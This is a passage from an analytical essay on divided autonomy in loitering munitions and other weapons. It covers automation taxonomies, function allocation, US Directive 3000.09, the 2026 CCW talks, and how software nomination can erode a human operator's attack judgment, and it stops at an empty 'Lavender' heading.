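Wickens has defended the approach. His account in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013) combines levels and stages into a "degree of automation", which rises when the machine has more authority and when it takes over later stages, such as deciding and acting. The conventional view is that a higher degree improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to step in after a failure. Wickens called this view elegant but perhaps too simple, because more automation does not always worsen people's response to failure. He thought good displays and training might explain the exceptions. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could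 answer some of the engineer David Kaber's doubts about its value in design.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of complex plants, also replied to Kaber and were much less patient. They said the concept of levels of automation had been in its infancy for 65 years, and objected that most of the supporting experiments tested students on laboratory tasks. They also listed design questions on which research into levels had given them no useful guidance. One of these, which bears directly on divided autonomy, is whether an operator should deal separately with many automated subsystems or with a single agent that represents them all.

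The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If displays and training can change how a given degree of automation affects people, as Wickens allowed, then the level alone does not determine how well a person can supervise a machine. He defends levels as a help in predicting performance, but they could be useful for predicting workload and still be a poor measure of control.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that any single scale assumes more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over an incision, while a land mine has little automation and gives people little control once they have laid it. On his chart, the two versions of the example munition would have the same degree of automation but different degrees of human control. The chart shows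 that a system can combine high automation with high human control, but Shneiderman gives no way to measure control, so a designer can't use the chart to determine when a system has achieved both.

### Dividing work by ability

The profile records a division of work but gives a designer no method for choosing one. That choice is called function allocation, and its classic method comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control by the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues. They listed what people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could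 then give each task to whichever was better at it.

The example munition mostly follows Fitts's list. The machine does the long, repetitive search and the rapid steering, and the person exercises judgment. But pattern recognition, which the list assigned to people in 1951, has since moved to machines. This shows a weakness in using the list to justify human approval, because a justification based only on people's better judgment disappears once software judges as well as they do. Other reasons for human approval don't depend on performance. Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument that decisions about people's lives belong to a moral agent would still apply if a machine made fewer mistakes than any soldier.

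The method also needs data that designers rarely have. In 1985, the researcher Harold Price wrote that comparing people with machines would require large amounts of data on human performance, matched to the conditions of each new design. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," he added. Jamieson and Skraaning quote this passage with approval.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the practice of comparing people with machines to decide which should do each task. The title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argued that such lists rest on the mistaken assumption that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Automation changes the remaining work, they wrote, because people have to learn what the machine does, notice when it goes wrong and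 adapt their routines to it. They thought that even a more refined list would omit these new tasks, and they wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together.

*Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* draws the same contrast for cars, between asking "who does what" and "how to work together". It lists skills that a driver needs because the car drives itself, such as fighting off boredom while monitoring routine travel and practising manual driving to avoid losing the ability.

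In the example munition, the operator still approves the target, but automating the search changes what they know when they do. A pilot who has flown a drone along a road by hand for half an hour has seen the traffic, the market stalls and the farm the tractors come from, so they already know something about the place when a vehicle appears. The munition's operator can open the video but doesn't have to, and may first see the road when a picture arrives with a box around one vehicle. Anyone who argues that automating navigation and sensing leaves the attack decision unchanged therefore has to show that the operator gets this knowledge of the place in some other way.

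### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She wrote that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of tasks, usually including the hard ones of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

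Automation makes it harder for operators to monitor a system and to take over from it. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and an operator who seldom performs a task by hand loses the skill to do it in an emergency. Checking the computer's decisions is also difficult if designers installed it because it decides faster, or on more information, than a person can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

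Her reasoning needs some adjustment for a weapon like the example munition. Designers left approval to the operator mainly for legal and moral reasons, not because they couldn't automate it. Amir's report on the Swedish drone that chose and struck its own target shows that they can. Her point about skill still applies, because the operator needs to recognise vehicles to approve targets. An operator who learned to do this by searching for them will get less practice once software does the searching, and a recruit who trains only on nominations may never acquire the skill.

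### Authority without responsibility

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, who study how pilots, controllers and automation share work, turned such criticisms into tests for designers. Their *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014) lists five requirements. Each person or machine must be capable of each function it receives, and also of all its functions together. The division of functions must create reasonable teamwork and suit the way the work changes over time. It should also result from deliberate decisions rather than from automating whatever is easiest.

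The difference between single functions and the whole set is easy to overlook. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to judge a nomination properly, and one munition sends three an hour. The work takes six minutes an hour. If the army gives the same operator 12 munitions, it takes

12 × 3 × 2 = 72 minutes an hour

which is impossible, even though the operator is capable of judging any one of the nominations. The automation profile of each munition is still (8, 9, 5, 6). A review of a single munition would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how many of them one person has to supervise.

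Feigh and Pritchett also warn about a mismatch between authority and responsibility. They use authority to mean performing a function and responsibility to mean being answerable for its outcome. A designer can give a machine authority, but a person usually remains responsible for what it does. That person then has reason to monitor the machine, so automating the function creates a monitoring task that no one included when allocating functions.

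In the example munition, the software has authority over classification, but the operator may have to answer for a strike on a wrongly classified vehicle and so needs to check the label. If the picture is good enough and there is time, this monitoring task is reasonable and the mismatch between authority and responsibility does little harm. Otherwise, the operator answers for a classification that somebody else's software made and nobody in the crew could check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' ordering of ability, authority and responsibility prohibits this outcome. Feigh and Pritchett's test helps a designer find it early by listing every function that a machine performs and a person answers for.

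### Designing for interdependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method built around the question that Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask. The method starts from interdependence, the ways in which one party's task relies on what another party does, shows or can be told to do. Interdependence can be required, as when the munition cannot attack without approval, or optional but useful, as when a second photograph would help an operator who could have answered without it.

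The designer breaks the activity into tasks and lists the abilities each task needs, then rates how well each party could perform the task and how much the others could help. The designer uses these ratings to work out what the parties need from one another, under three headings. Observability means that each party can perceive the relevant facts about the other's state and about the task. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. Directability means that each party can influence what the other does. The machine may also need something from the person.

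The table applies the three headings to the example munition. In the approval row, the operator performs the task and the munition depends on them. In the other rows, the needs listed are the operator's.

| Function | Observe | Predict | Direct | What the example munition provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Where the munition is and which ground it has covered | Where it will go next, and what it will do if the link fails | Keep it away from part of the area | A known rule for link failure, but no way to redirect the flight |
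| Sensing | What the cameras see, and what trees or smoke hide | When the picture will become unreliable | Ask for a wider view or another angle | Video, but no way to make requests |
| Classifying | The features behind a label, and the objects that the software discarded nearby | Which objects the software tends to confuse | Correct a wrong label | A label and a score |
| Nominating a target | The object and its surroundings | How close a match leads to a nomination | Change the target types during the flight | A picture with a box, and target types that the crew fixed before launch |
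| Approving | Whether the operator has received the picture | How long an answer may take | Alert the operator before the vehicle leaves the camera's view | An answer of yes or no, without a reason |
| Engaging | The target and anyone approaching it during the dive | Where the warhead will hit, and the last moment for an abort | Abort the dive | Video and an abort command, while the link holds |
| Assessing | The condition of the target after the explosion | When another drone can reach the spot | Send that drone | The last video, and sometimes another drone |

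The last column shows that the design gives the operator quite good means of stopping an attack but very few of investigating one. Almost all the gaps concern navigation, sensing, classification and nomination, which people who favour dividing autonomy tend to regard as harmless preparation. An automation profile would not reveal these gaps, because closing them need not change who performs any function.

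When the operator's role is to approve targets, as in the row for approving, it is easy for the operator to miss that the munition receives only a "no" and not the reason for it. In the earlier example, the operator rejects the howitzer because a school bus is beside it. Depending on its programming, the munition may then ignore the howitzer for the rest of the flight, or nominate it again ten seconds later with the bus still there. If the operator could answer "wait", the munition would keep the howitzer in view and nominate it again after the bus had left. The operator's reason would then affect what the machine does next, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by tracking.

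Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as partners or teammates, and names Johnson's group among those he disagrees with. He thinks computers should support human activity and that people should remain clearly responsible for it. The disagreement makes little difference to the table, because a commander who regards the munition purely as a tool still needs to see what it is doing, know what it will do next and be able to change it.

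### What the tools imply for a divided weapon

All of these methods are compatible with dividing autonomy. Fitts's list recommends a division, the four-stage model was built to describe one, and interdependence analysis assumes that people and machines will do different things. But the later work undermines the inference that a person must control the attack because they hold the approval and the machine holds only the functions around it. Whether that follows depends on what the operator can learn from the other subsystems and get them to do.

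Interdependence analysis is also incomplete, because it identifies the connections a person could use but not how many of them meaningful human control requires. It does make disagreements about that standard more specific. For example, two engineers could argue about whether an operator must be able to ask to see the target from another angle before a strike, a requirement that someone can write into a contract and test.

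Such requirements are especially hard to meet on drones, because most of the missing items in the table need more radio contact, and designers automated navigation and sensing largely because jamming made that contact unreliable. In the example hour over the road, the munition sends three pictures. If it also sent one of every vehicle that the software discarded, it would send 200, and the operator would be back to searching by hand. A designer can limit the number of extra pictures by having the munition send only those of discarded objects close to a nominated target, or by having it photograph each target from two sides before it sends an approval request. The second measure uses flying time but adds only one picture per target, and it would have revealed every red cross in the invented case of the four ambulances.

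## The case for reserving only the attack decision to people

Most official policy on autonomous weapons follows the more permissive of the two answers, which is that people decide what to attack and machines may do the rest.

1. Law and morality require human judgment about what an army attacks.
2. People exercise that judgment when they select a target and engage it.
3. Designers can separate navigation and the other functions from selecting and engaging.
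4. Designers may therefore automate those other functions freely.

### Support for the premises

The first premise has the broadest support. The law of armed conflict places its duties on states and people, and a machine cannot bear them. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Amoroso and Tamburrini's point about moral agents supports the premise on other grounds, as does Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's remark that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

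Governments agree much less about how much judgment the premise requires. Türkiye said at the Geneva talks in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment add no standard to existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The US mission to the UN said in 2016, according to Just Security, that it had deliberately left "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague because the right level changes with the weapon's surroundings.

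The argument for the second premise is that selecting a target turns a general intention to fight into a decision to destroy a particular thing. Until then, a mission can still end with nobody hurt. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core feature of an autonomous weapon.

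A thought experiment supports the third premise. If a human pilot replaced the example munition's autopilot and flew the same route at the same speed, the operator would face the same decision about the same vehicle. But if software replaced the operator, a machine would decide what to destroy. The US directive reflects this difference by excluding unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are. A surveillance drone could fly the munition's search pattern with the same navigation software, and the directive would not apply to it.

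### How policy draws the line

The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions", and its definition of an autonomous weapon depends only on them. The 2012 US directive uses nearly the same test. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

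The directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself onto the target at the end. It may do these things by itself only if an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot do the operator's selecting.

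If approving a nomination counts as selecting a target, the example munition is semi-autonomous under these rules and is exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. In that review, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone and anything other than the target. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

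If a designer gave the munition's operator 30 seconds to veto an attack instead of requiring approval first, the munition would need the senior review. New navigation software would not require that review if the approval step stayed. The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, but the line between the categories determines who has to approve a weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons still have to pass realistic tests and a legal review, and they must allow appropriate levels of human judgment.

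Both categories must also meet requirements for the operator's interface, so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These three requirements are sensible, but they all concern the state of the machine, so a screen could meet them and still show the operator a grey block where the vehicle should be. A reviewer could object to that screen only by citing the general phrase about informed decisions.

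Diplomats in Geneva have worked on a similar definition in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's June 2026 draft, as Sari quotes it, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. The group negotiated over the verb "identify". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, described a day of talks on wording that the ICRC had proposed for the critical functions. By early 2026, the chair had restored "identify" alongside the other two verbs, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

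Adding "identify" to "select and engage" can narrow the definition, because a weapon then has to perform all three functions to fall under it. Suppose scouts identify 12 enemy tanks and a munition picks which three to hit. The munition selects and engages the targets, but its maker could argue that the definition doesn't cover it because people identified them.

### Precautions before and during an attack

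The second premise places human judgment in selecting and engaging a target, but the legal duties of precaution cover a longer period. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, though both accept that the law of armed conflict limits their attacks.

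Approving the attack is one of several points at which the law requires someone to consider civilians. For the example munition, someone exercises legal judgment before it nominates a target, first when choosing the size of the warhead and again when drawing a search area that contains a school. The duty to cancel the attack continues into the dive, when the school bus may pull up beside the howitzer.

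Someone who holds the permissive view can accept all this and amend the premise. People choose the example munition's warhead, search area and target types, and they can abort the attack during most of the dive, so human judgment is available at each of these points. But the amended premise supports a narrower conclusion. Reserving the approval to a person is no longer enough, because a person must also make the decisions before launch and be able to call off the attack after approving it.

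Verification is a further difficulty because the law requires only what is feasible, and what an operator can feasibly check depends on what engineers built months earlier. An operator with one picture and no way to get another may have done everything feasible with it. If a second picture would have taken the munition 20 seconds of flying time, the engineers could have made a better check feasible. An approval can therefore satisfy the operator's own duty even though a different allocation of functions would have allowed better verification.

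### How navigation affects the decision

The substitution test for the third premise holds the route and speed constant. Real navigation software sets them, or at least sets the order in which the munition searches its area, and that affects who is near the target and how long the operator has to decide.

Suppose an armoured vehicle is driving at 10 metres a second towards a village 3,000 metres away. The munition's dive takes 20 seconds, and the operator wants the explosion to happen before the vehicle reaches the first houses. The time available for the decision is

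distance to the village / vehicle's speed − delay before nomination − length of the dive

If the munition happens to be overhead and nominates the vehicle at once, the operator has

3,000 / 10 − 0 − 20 = 280 seconds

If the search pattern takes the munition to the far end of the area first and it nominates the vehicle 200 seconds later, the operator has

3,000 / 10 − 200 − 20 = 80 seconds

An operator who needs two minutes to judge a nomination properly can do so in the first case but not in the second, even though the cases differ only in the search pattern. The operator, vehicle, approval button and automation profile are the same. The direction of approach also matters because it determines which side of a vehicle the camera sees first. In the invented case of the armoured ambulances, each red cross was visible from only one side.

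Supporters of the permissive view can reasonably reply that many things affect an attack without being judgments about it. A lorry driver who delivers shells late also changes how long a gun crew has to decide, but nobody thinks the driver is choosing targets. The operator with 80 seconds can reject the nomination. The army would then lose a target, but no civilians would be harmed. If the operator is willing to let targets escape, bad navigation mostly leads to missed opportunities to attack.

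This reply shows that navigation can affect an attack decision without replacing it, but not that designers may automate navigation freely. The lorry driver can phone to say that the shells will be late, and the gun crew can ask for another road. But the operator of the example munition can't see how soon it will reach the village and can't redirect it. An operator who doesn't know that only 80 seconds remain may spend two minutes studying the picture and then approve a strike that lands among houses.

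The US directive treats time and place as part of control. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or obtain further input from the operator. At the Geneva talks, Türkiye said it understood one paragraph of the experts' text to permit autonomous navigation within mission parameters that a person has authorised in advance. Both positions allow a machine to navigate, but neither lets it choose freely when and where an attack may happen. A more defensible third premise would be that designers may automate navigation if people set its limits and the operator learns how navigation has affected the time and place of the attack.

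### A tank formation that scatters

Under the directive, an operator can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. One decision can then cover several strikes, but only if the weapon can distinguish members of the group from similar objects outside it.

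Just Security's 2026 analysis tests the definition with a hard case. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to look for cover. Just Security considers it unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and says the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with selecting the group. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it would also be unclear how much responsibility fell on the commander who had approved the original formation as a target.

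Some arithmetic shows how much the drones would have to settle by themselves. A tank that moves at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the tanks scattered right after the detection and could go in any direction, then by the time of the launch each might be anywhere in a circle of

π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres

The circle keeps growing while the swarm is in flight. Suppose the formation had ten tanks and the circle also contains five others of the same model, some perhaps abandoned or in friendly hands. If the software recognises only the model, a tank it picks at random has a two in three chance of being one the commander selected. In practice the software is now searching for a class of target, and the definition excludes such a search.

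In September, the chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded an understanding on a closely related question: a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined. If they give the system only a category, and it determines which objects within that category to engage, the weapon still counts as autonomous. On this reading, if nothing besides their model connects each of the scattered tanks to the original decision, they are no longer a specific group and the swarm is selecting targets. A reconnaissance drone that kept all ten in view and passed on their positions would provide such a connection.

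The US directive is harder to apply to the case because it allows for homing missiles that find their target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The rule works well for a missile fired at a lone warship in open sea. But it sets no minimum probability, so a brigade could argue that 67 percent was the most its tactics could achieve.

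### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance alone doesn't make a weapon autonomous under either the directive or the ICRC's definition. Leaving this function to software is the easiest part of the division to defend, because the software only steers the weapon to a target that a person has chosen.

However, the farther a drone guides itself, the longer the period in which the approval may be out of date. The Ukrainian drones described earlier guide themselves over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 2.5 to 25 seconds at an assumed speed of 40 metres a second. Very little can change in 2.5 seconds, but in 25 seconds a bus travelling at 10 metres a second covers 250 metres, enough to bring it from behind a hill to the side of the target. The operator can abort if the radio link still works. But terminal guidance exists largely for flights on which jamming has cut the link, and then nobody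 can carry out the duty to cancel the attack.

Another problem arises when the software loses track of the target. Suppose smoke hides the approved vehicle for two seconds, and when it clears, the software locks on to a similar vehicle parked beside it, which the munition then strikes. Under the directive, this is an unintended engagement, which designers must make less likely, but it wouldn't make the munition an autonomous weapon. A designer could have the munition break off whenever it loses the target, though this would waste more munitions. If it instead searches for the best remaining match, it selects a new target after the approval, and "terminal guidance" no longer accurately describes what it does.

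### What is known about four drones

Claims about real weapons are hard to check because makers, armies and their enemies all have reasons to exaggerate or play down what the software does. The table lists accounts from Just Security and what each one depends on.

| System | Reported division of work | Basis of the account | Category under the directive, if the account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
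| Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (earlier versions) | People mostly pilot it until the final dive, and it can pursue a selected target if the link fails | A description of its technical features | Semi-autonomous |
| Altius 600 and 700, American drones | They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks, but an operator approves each engagement | The maker's marketing, and a 2023 interview with its chief executive | Disputed, because capability and use point to different categories |
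| Quadcopters of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strikes on Russian airfields | Operators chose the final target groups on screen, and software could steer, identify and prioritise targets after the signal failed | An account of the operation | Semi-autonomous, if each group was specific enough |
| V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025 | It can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator | Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that it is autonomous | Autonomous |

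Nobody disputes that Ukraine attacked the airfields, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish how much the software did on any one drone, because a video of an explosion looks the same whether a pilot or a program steered the last 200 metres. The Spiderweb account is at least compatible with the directive, which lets a weapon prioritise targets that people have selected. Parked bombers are also an easier case than tanks, since they stay where the operator saw them.

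Accounts of the V2U drone's autonomy are inconsistent. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but also states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy in a drone, and later in the same analysis that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Different definitions may explain part of this. CSIS describes genuine autonomy as the ability to take a goal, plan a route, find the target and work out how to strike it. The Pentagon directive's definition is less demanding and covers a drone that follows a stored route and then selects a target by itself. The V2U could therefore meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's. Its reported ability to select targets does not show how often it has done so in combat.

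A similar dispute concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 UN report described its use against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says precision strikes are a task for a human operator.

### Weapons that are semi-autonomous by doctrine

According to Just Security, some weapons that could attack by themselves are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy, and the Altius appears to be one. Such weapons fit both of the directive's main definitions, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The exemption from senior review also depends on intention, since it covers semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they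 are "intended to function" autonomously.

There is a case for relying on doctrine, since armies control most weapons through orders and training. Nothing in a rifle's design, for example, stops a soldier from shooting a prisoner. The directive also forbids regional commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exemption without specific approval, which gives the restriction some legal force inside the army.

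But a commander can change an order in an afternoon, and a weapon that already has the necessary software may need only a new setting. The pressure to change it will be strongest when the enemy jams the link that carries approvals. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has legislated on notification of such waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records, but the public has little way to check how the rules work in practice. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

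The Geneva chair took the opposite approach. He recorded that the experts' characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", and that they had considered but not adopted proposals based on its design purpose or primary function. The characterisation would cover an Altius that can complete an attack alone, even if an operator approved every strike. Changing a system's orders wouldn't change its classification. The drawback is that a drone whose operators approve each target falls into the same category as the V2U, although their users control them quite differently.

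The example munition would be a borderline case for a capability test, because a lock prevents it from diving until it receives approval. The munition is arguably capable of attacking alone if the lock is a single line in a settings file, but probably not if removing the lock would require new hardware. A capability test must therefore specify how hard it has to be to remove the human from the process.

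Official descriptions can also confuse rules with practice. A defence official told NOTUS that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that engage targets without further operator input. The statement may still describe past American practice. Just Security found no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct official statement ruling it out.

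### The rules as of December 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. There was still no sign of a published update in early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The memorandum barely indicates where a new directive would draw the line. It calls for faster adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, and Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it also makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and correct the system when necessary. That requirement covers all AI in national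 security, including software for navigation and sensing. If the Pentagon wrote the requirement into the directive, designers could no longer treat navigation and sensing as unimportant for control.

Just Security wants the update to specify how tightly an operator must define a target group. CSIS proposes a larger change, which would keep the directive's test of selecting and engaging targets but apply it to any software that can do both by commanding weapons, even if the software runs on a distant server. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS reported before the September deadline that the bill did not specify what that judgment would involve.

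Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon's new four-star command for drones and robots should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The nomination of its first permanent commander is due by 7 January.

In Geneva, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair had called the characterisation of autonomous weapons a working one, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft mandate from October under which governments would have negotiated a protocol, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years.

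At the review conference in November, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, ABC News reported. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a more positive press release from Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference. The release described a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because diplomats can draft an instrument before they agree whether it will be binding. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban, and the United States was among those opposed. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single government can block a treaty or any definition of the functions that a treaty would reserve to people.

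## The case that sensing and target nomination take over the judgment

Critics of divided autonomy start from the same approval button and ask what the person pressing it has to go on.

1. A decision is a person's own judgment only if that person could have decided otherwise, for reasons available to them.
2. Sensing and target nomination fix which objects the person sees, how the machine describes them and when they appear.
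3. In use, the person often lacks independent evidence about an object, or the time to consider it.
4. So a person may go on approving every attack after the judgment has passed to the machine.

Bode (2025) holds a version of this view in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. She argues that putting a human at the end of the process gives only the appearance of meaningful control, and that focusing on the last step distracts people from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

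### What counts as an available reason

The first premise requires that the operator have some way to discover that a nomination is wrong. The power to veto is not enough, because the operator with the blurred pictures had that too.

One objection is that trust in a reliable machine is itself a reason to approve what it nominates. A doctor who prescribes based on a blood test has not examined the blood, and nobody concludes that the laboratory chose the treatment. But if the software is right 90 percent of the time, that record gives the operator the same reason to approve every nomination and no help in finding the one in ten that is wrong. Deciding to use software with that error rate is a judgment, but someone makes it once for the whole batch, usually someone other than the operator. The doctor can also see the patient, and can repeat the test if the result doesn't fit the symptoms.

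### What the reviewer never sees

Suppose a search area contains 20 lawful targets and 1,000 other objects. The software flags 18 of the targets and 20 of the other objects. Because the other objects are so numerous, 20 of its 38 nominations, or 53 percent, are wrong. The software still performs well by the usual measures, since it finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the other objects.

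Two reviewers, one careful and one hasty, go through the 38 nominations.

| | Careful reviewer | Hasty reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets approved | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Strikes approved | 22 | 34 |
| Wrong strikes | 4 (18%) | 16 (47%) |
| Lawful targets never shown | 2 | 2 |

A person approved every strike in both columns, so both would satisfy a rule that required only approval. The table also shows that review has some value, because the careful reviewer prevented 12 wrong strikes that the hasty one allowed. But neither reviewer could add a target, because neither saw the two targets the software missed or the 980 objects it correctly discarded.

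When the software misses a target, as when bad navigation loses one, civilians are usually not harmed. But Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol also requires attackers who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage to attack the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the software nominates an ammunition lorry parked beside a clinic and misses another on an empty road, the reviewer doesn't know there is a choice.

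The result also depends on the threshold for a match, which someone sets before the reviewer begins. Suppose a commander wants more targets and has the threshold lowered, so that the software now flags 19 lawful targets and 60 other objects. The careful reviewer still rejects 80 percent of the wrong nominations, which leaves 12 of them:

12 / (19 + 12) = 39 percent wrong

The reviewer has worked exactly as well as before, but the share of wrong strikes has more than doubled.

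Software also affects how a reviewer sees the objects that do get through. An operator who receives an unmarked picture has to work out what is in it, but one who sees a box labelled "armoured vehicle" only has to agree or disagree. The search pattern also affects how long the operator has before a vehicle reaches a village. In an essay on American targeting, Brian Hudson wrote that AI can shape lethal force by determining what looks urgent, what rises to the top of a list and "which facts never appear at all".

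### Two checks on one picture

The software and the operator seem to provide two separate checks on each target. How much the second one adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

P(both wrong) = P(software wrong) × P(person wrong, given that the software is wrong)

Suppose tests show that the operator mistakes an ordinary object for a target 2 percent of the time, as often as the software does. If their errors were independent, the operator would approve

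20 × 0.02 = 0.4

of the 20 wrong nominations, or fewer than one. But those 20 are not ordinary objects. Out of 1,000, they are the ones that looked most like targets to a camera, and an operator who sees the same frame will probably find many of them convincing as well. If the operator mistakes half of them for targets, 10 get through, which is 25 times as many. The operator need not be careless or too trusting for this to happen.

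A person who looks again at the same picture can still catch some errors. If the picture is clear and the software has labelled a tractor as a tank, the person may notice at once. But if the picture itself is misleading, as with an inflatable decoy or an ambulance whose red cross faces away from the camera, the person has no more information than the software had. Correcting that kind of error takes different evidence, such as a view from the other side, an intercepted radio call or a scout's report. Even a second source may not be independent, and if the label on the screen and the map both come from the same old database, their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

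### What a low rejection rate can mean

An operator who approves almost everything may be a rubber stamp, or may be working with very good software. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish the two, because it combines three quantities:

rejection rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here *e* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong nominations that the operator rejects, and *f* is the share of correct ones that the operator rejects. Suppose two operators each reject 2 of 100 nominations and never reject a correct one, so *f* is zero. The first has accurate software and catches every mistake:

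0.02 × 1.00 = 0.02

The second has poor software and catches one mistake in ten:

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

The first operator's 98 strikes are all correct. Of the second operator's 98, 18 are wrong.

An army can measure *d* directly by inserting proposals it knows are wrong, such as pictures of tractors and ambulances labelled "armoured vehicle". Out of 20 inserted proposals, the first operator should reject all or nearly all, and the second about two. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags.

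During the test, a lock must ensure that approving a false proposal can never launch a weapon. The inserted mistakes must resemble the software's real ones and arrive at the usual pace. Testers should also include nominations known to be correct, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Twenty mistakes is a small sample, since someone who catches only 86 percent of mistakes has about a one in 20 chance of catching all 20. A poor score could result from inadequate pictures, too little time or misplaced trust in the machine. Testers could investigate the cause by repeating the exercise with better pictures, then with more time.

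### Lavender

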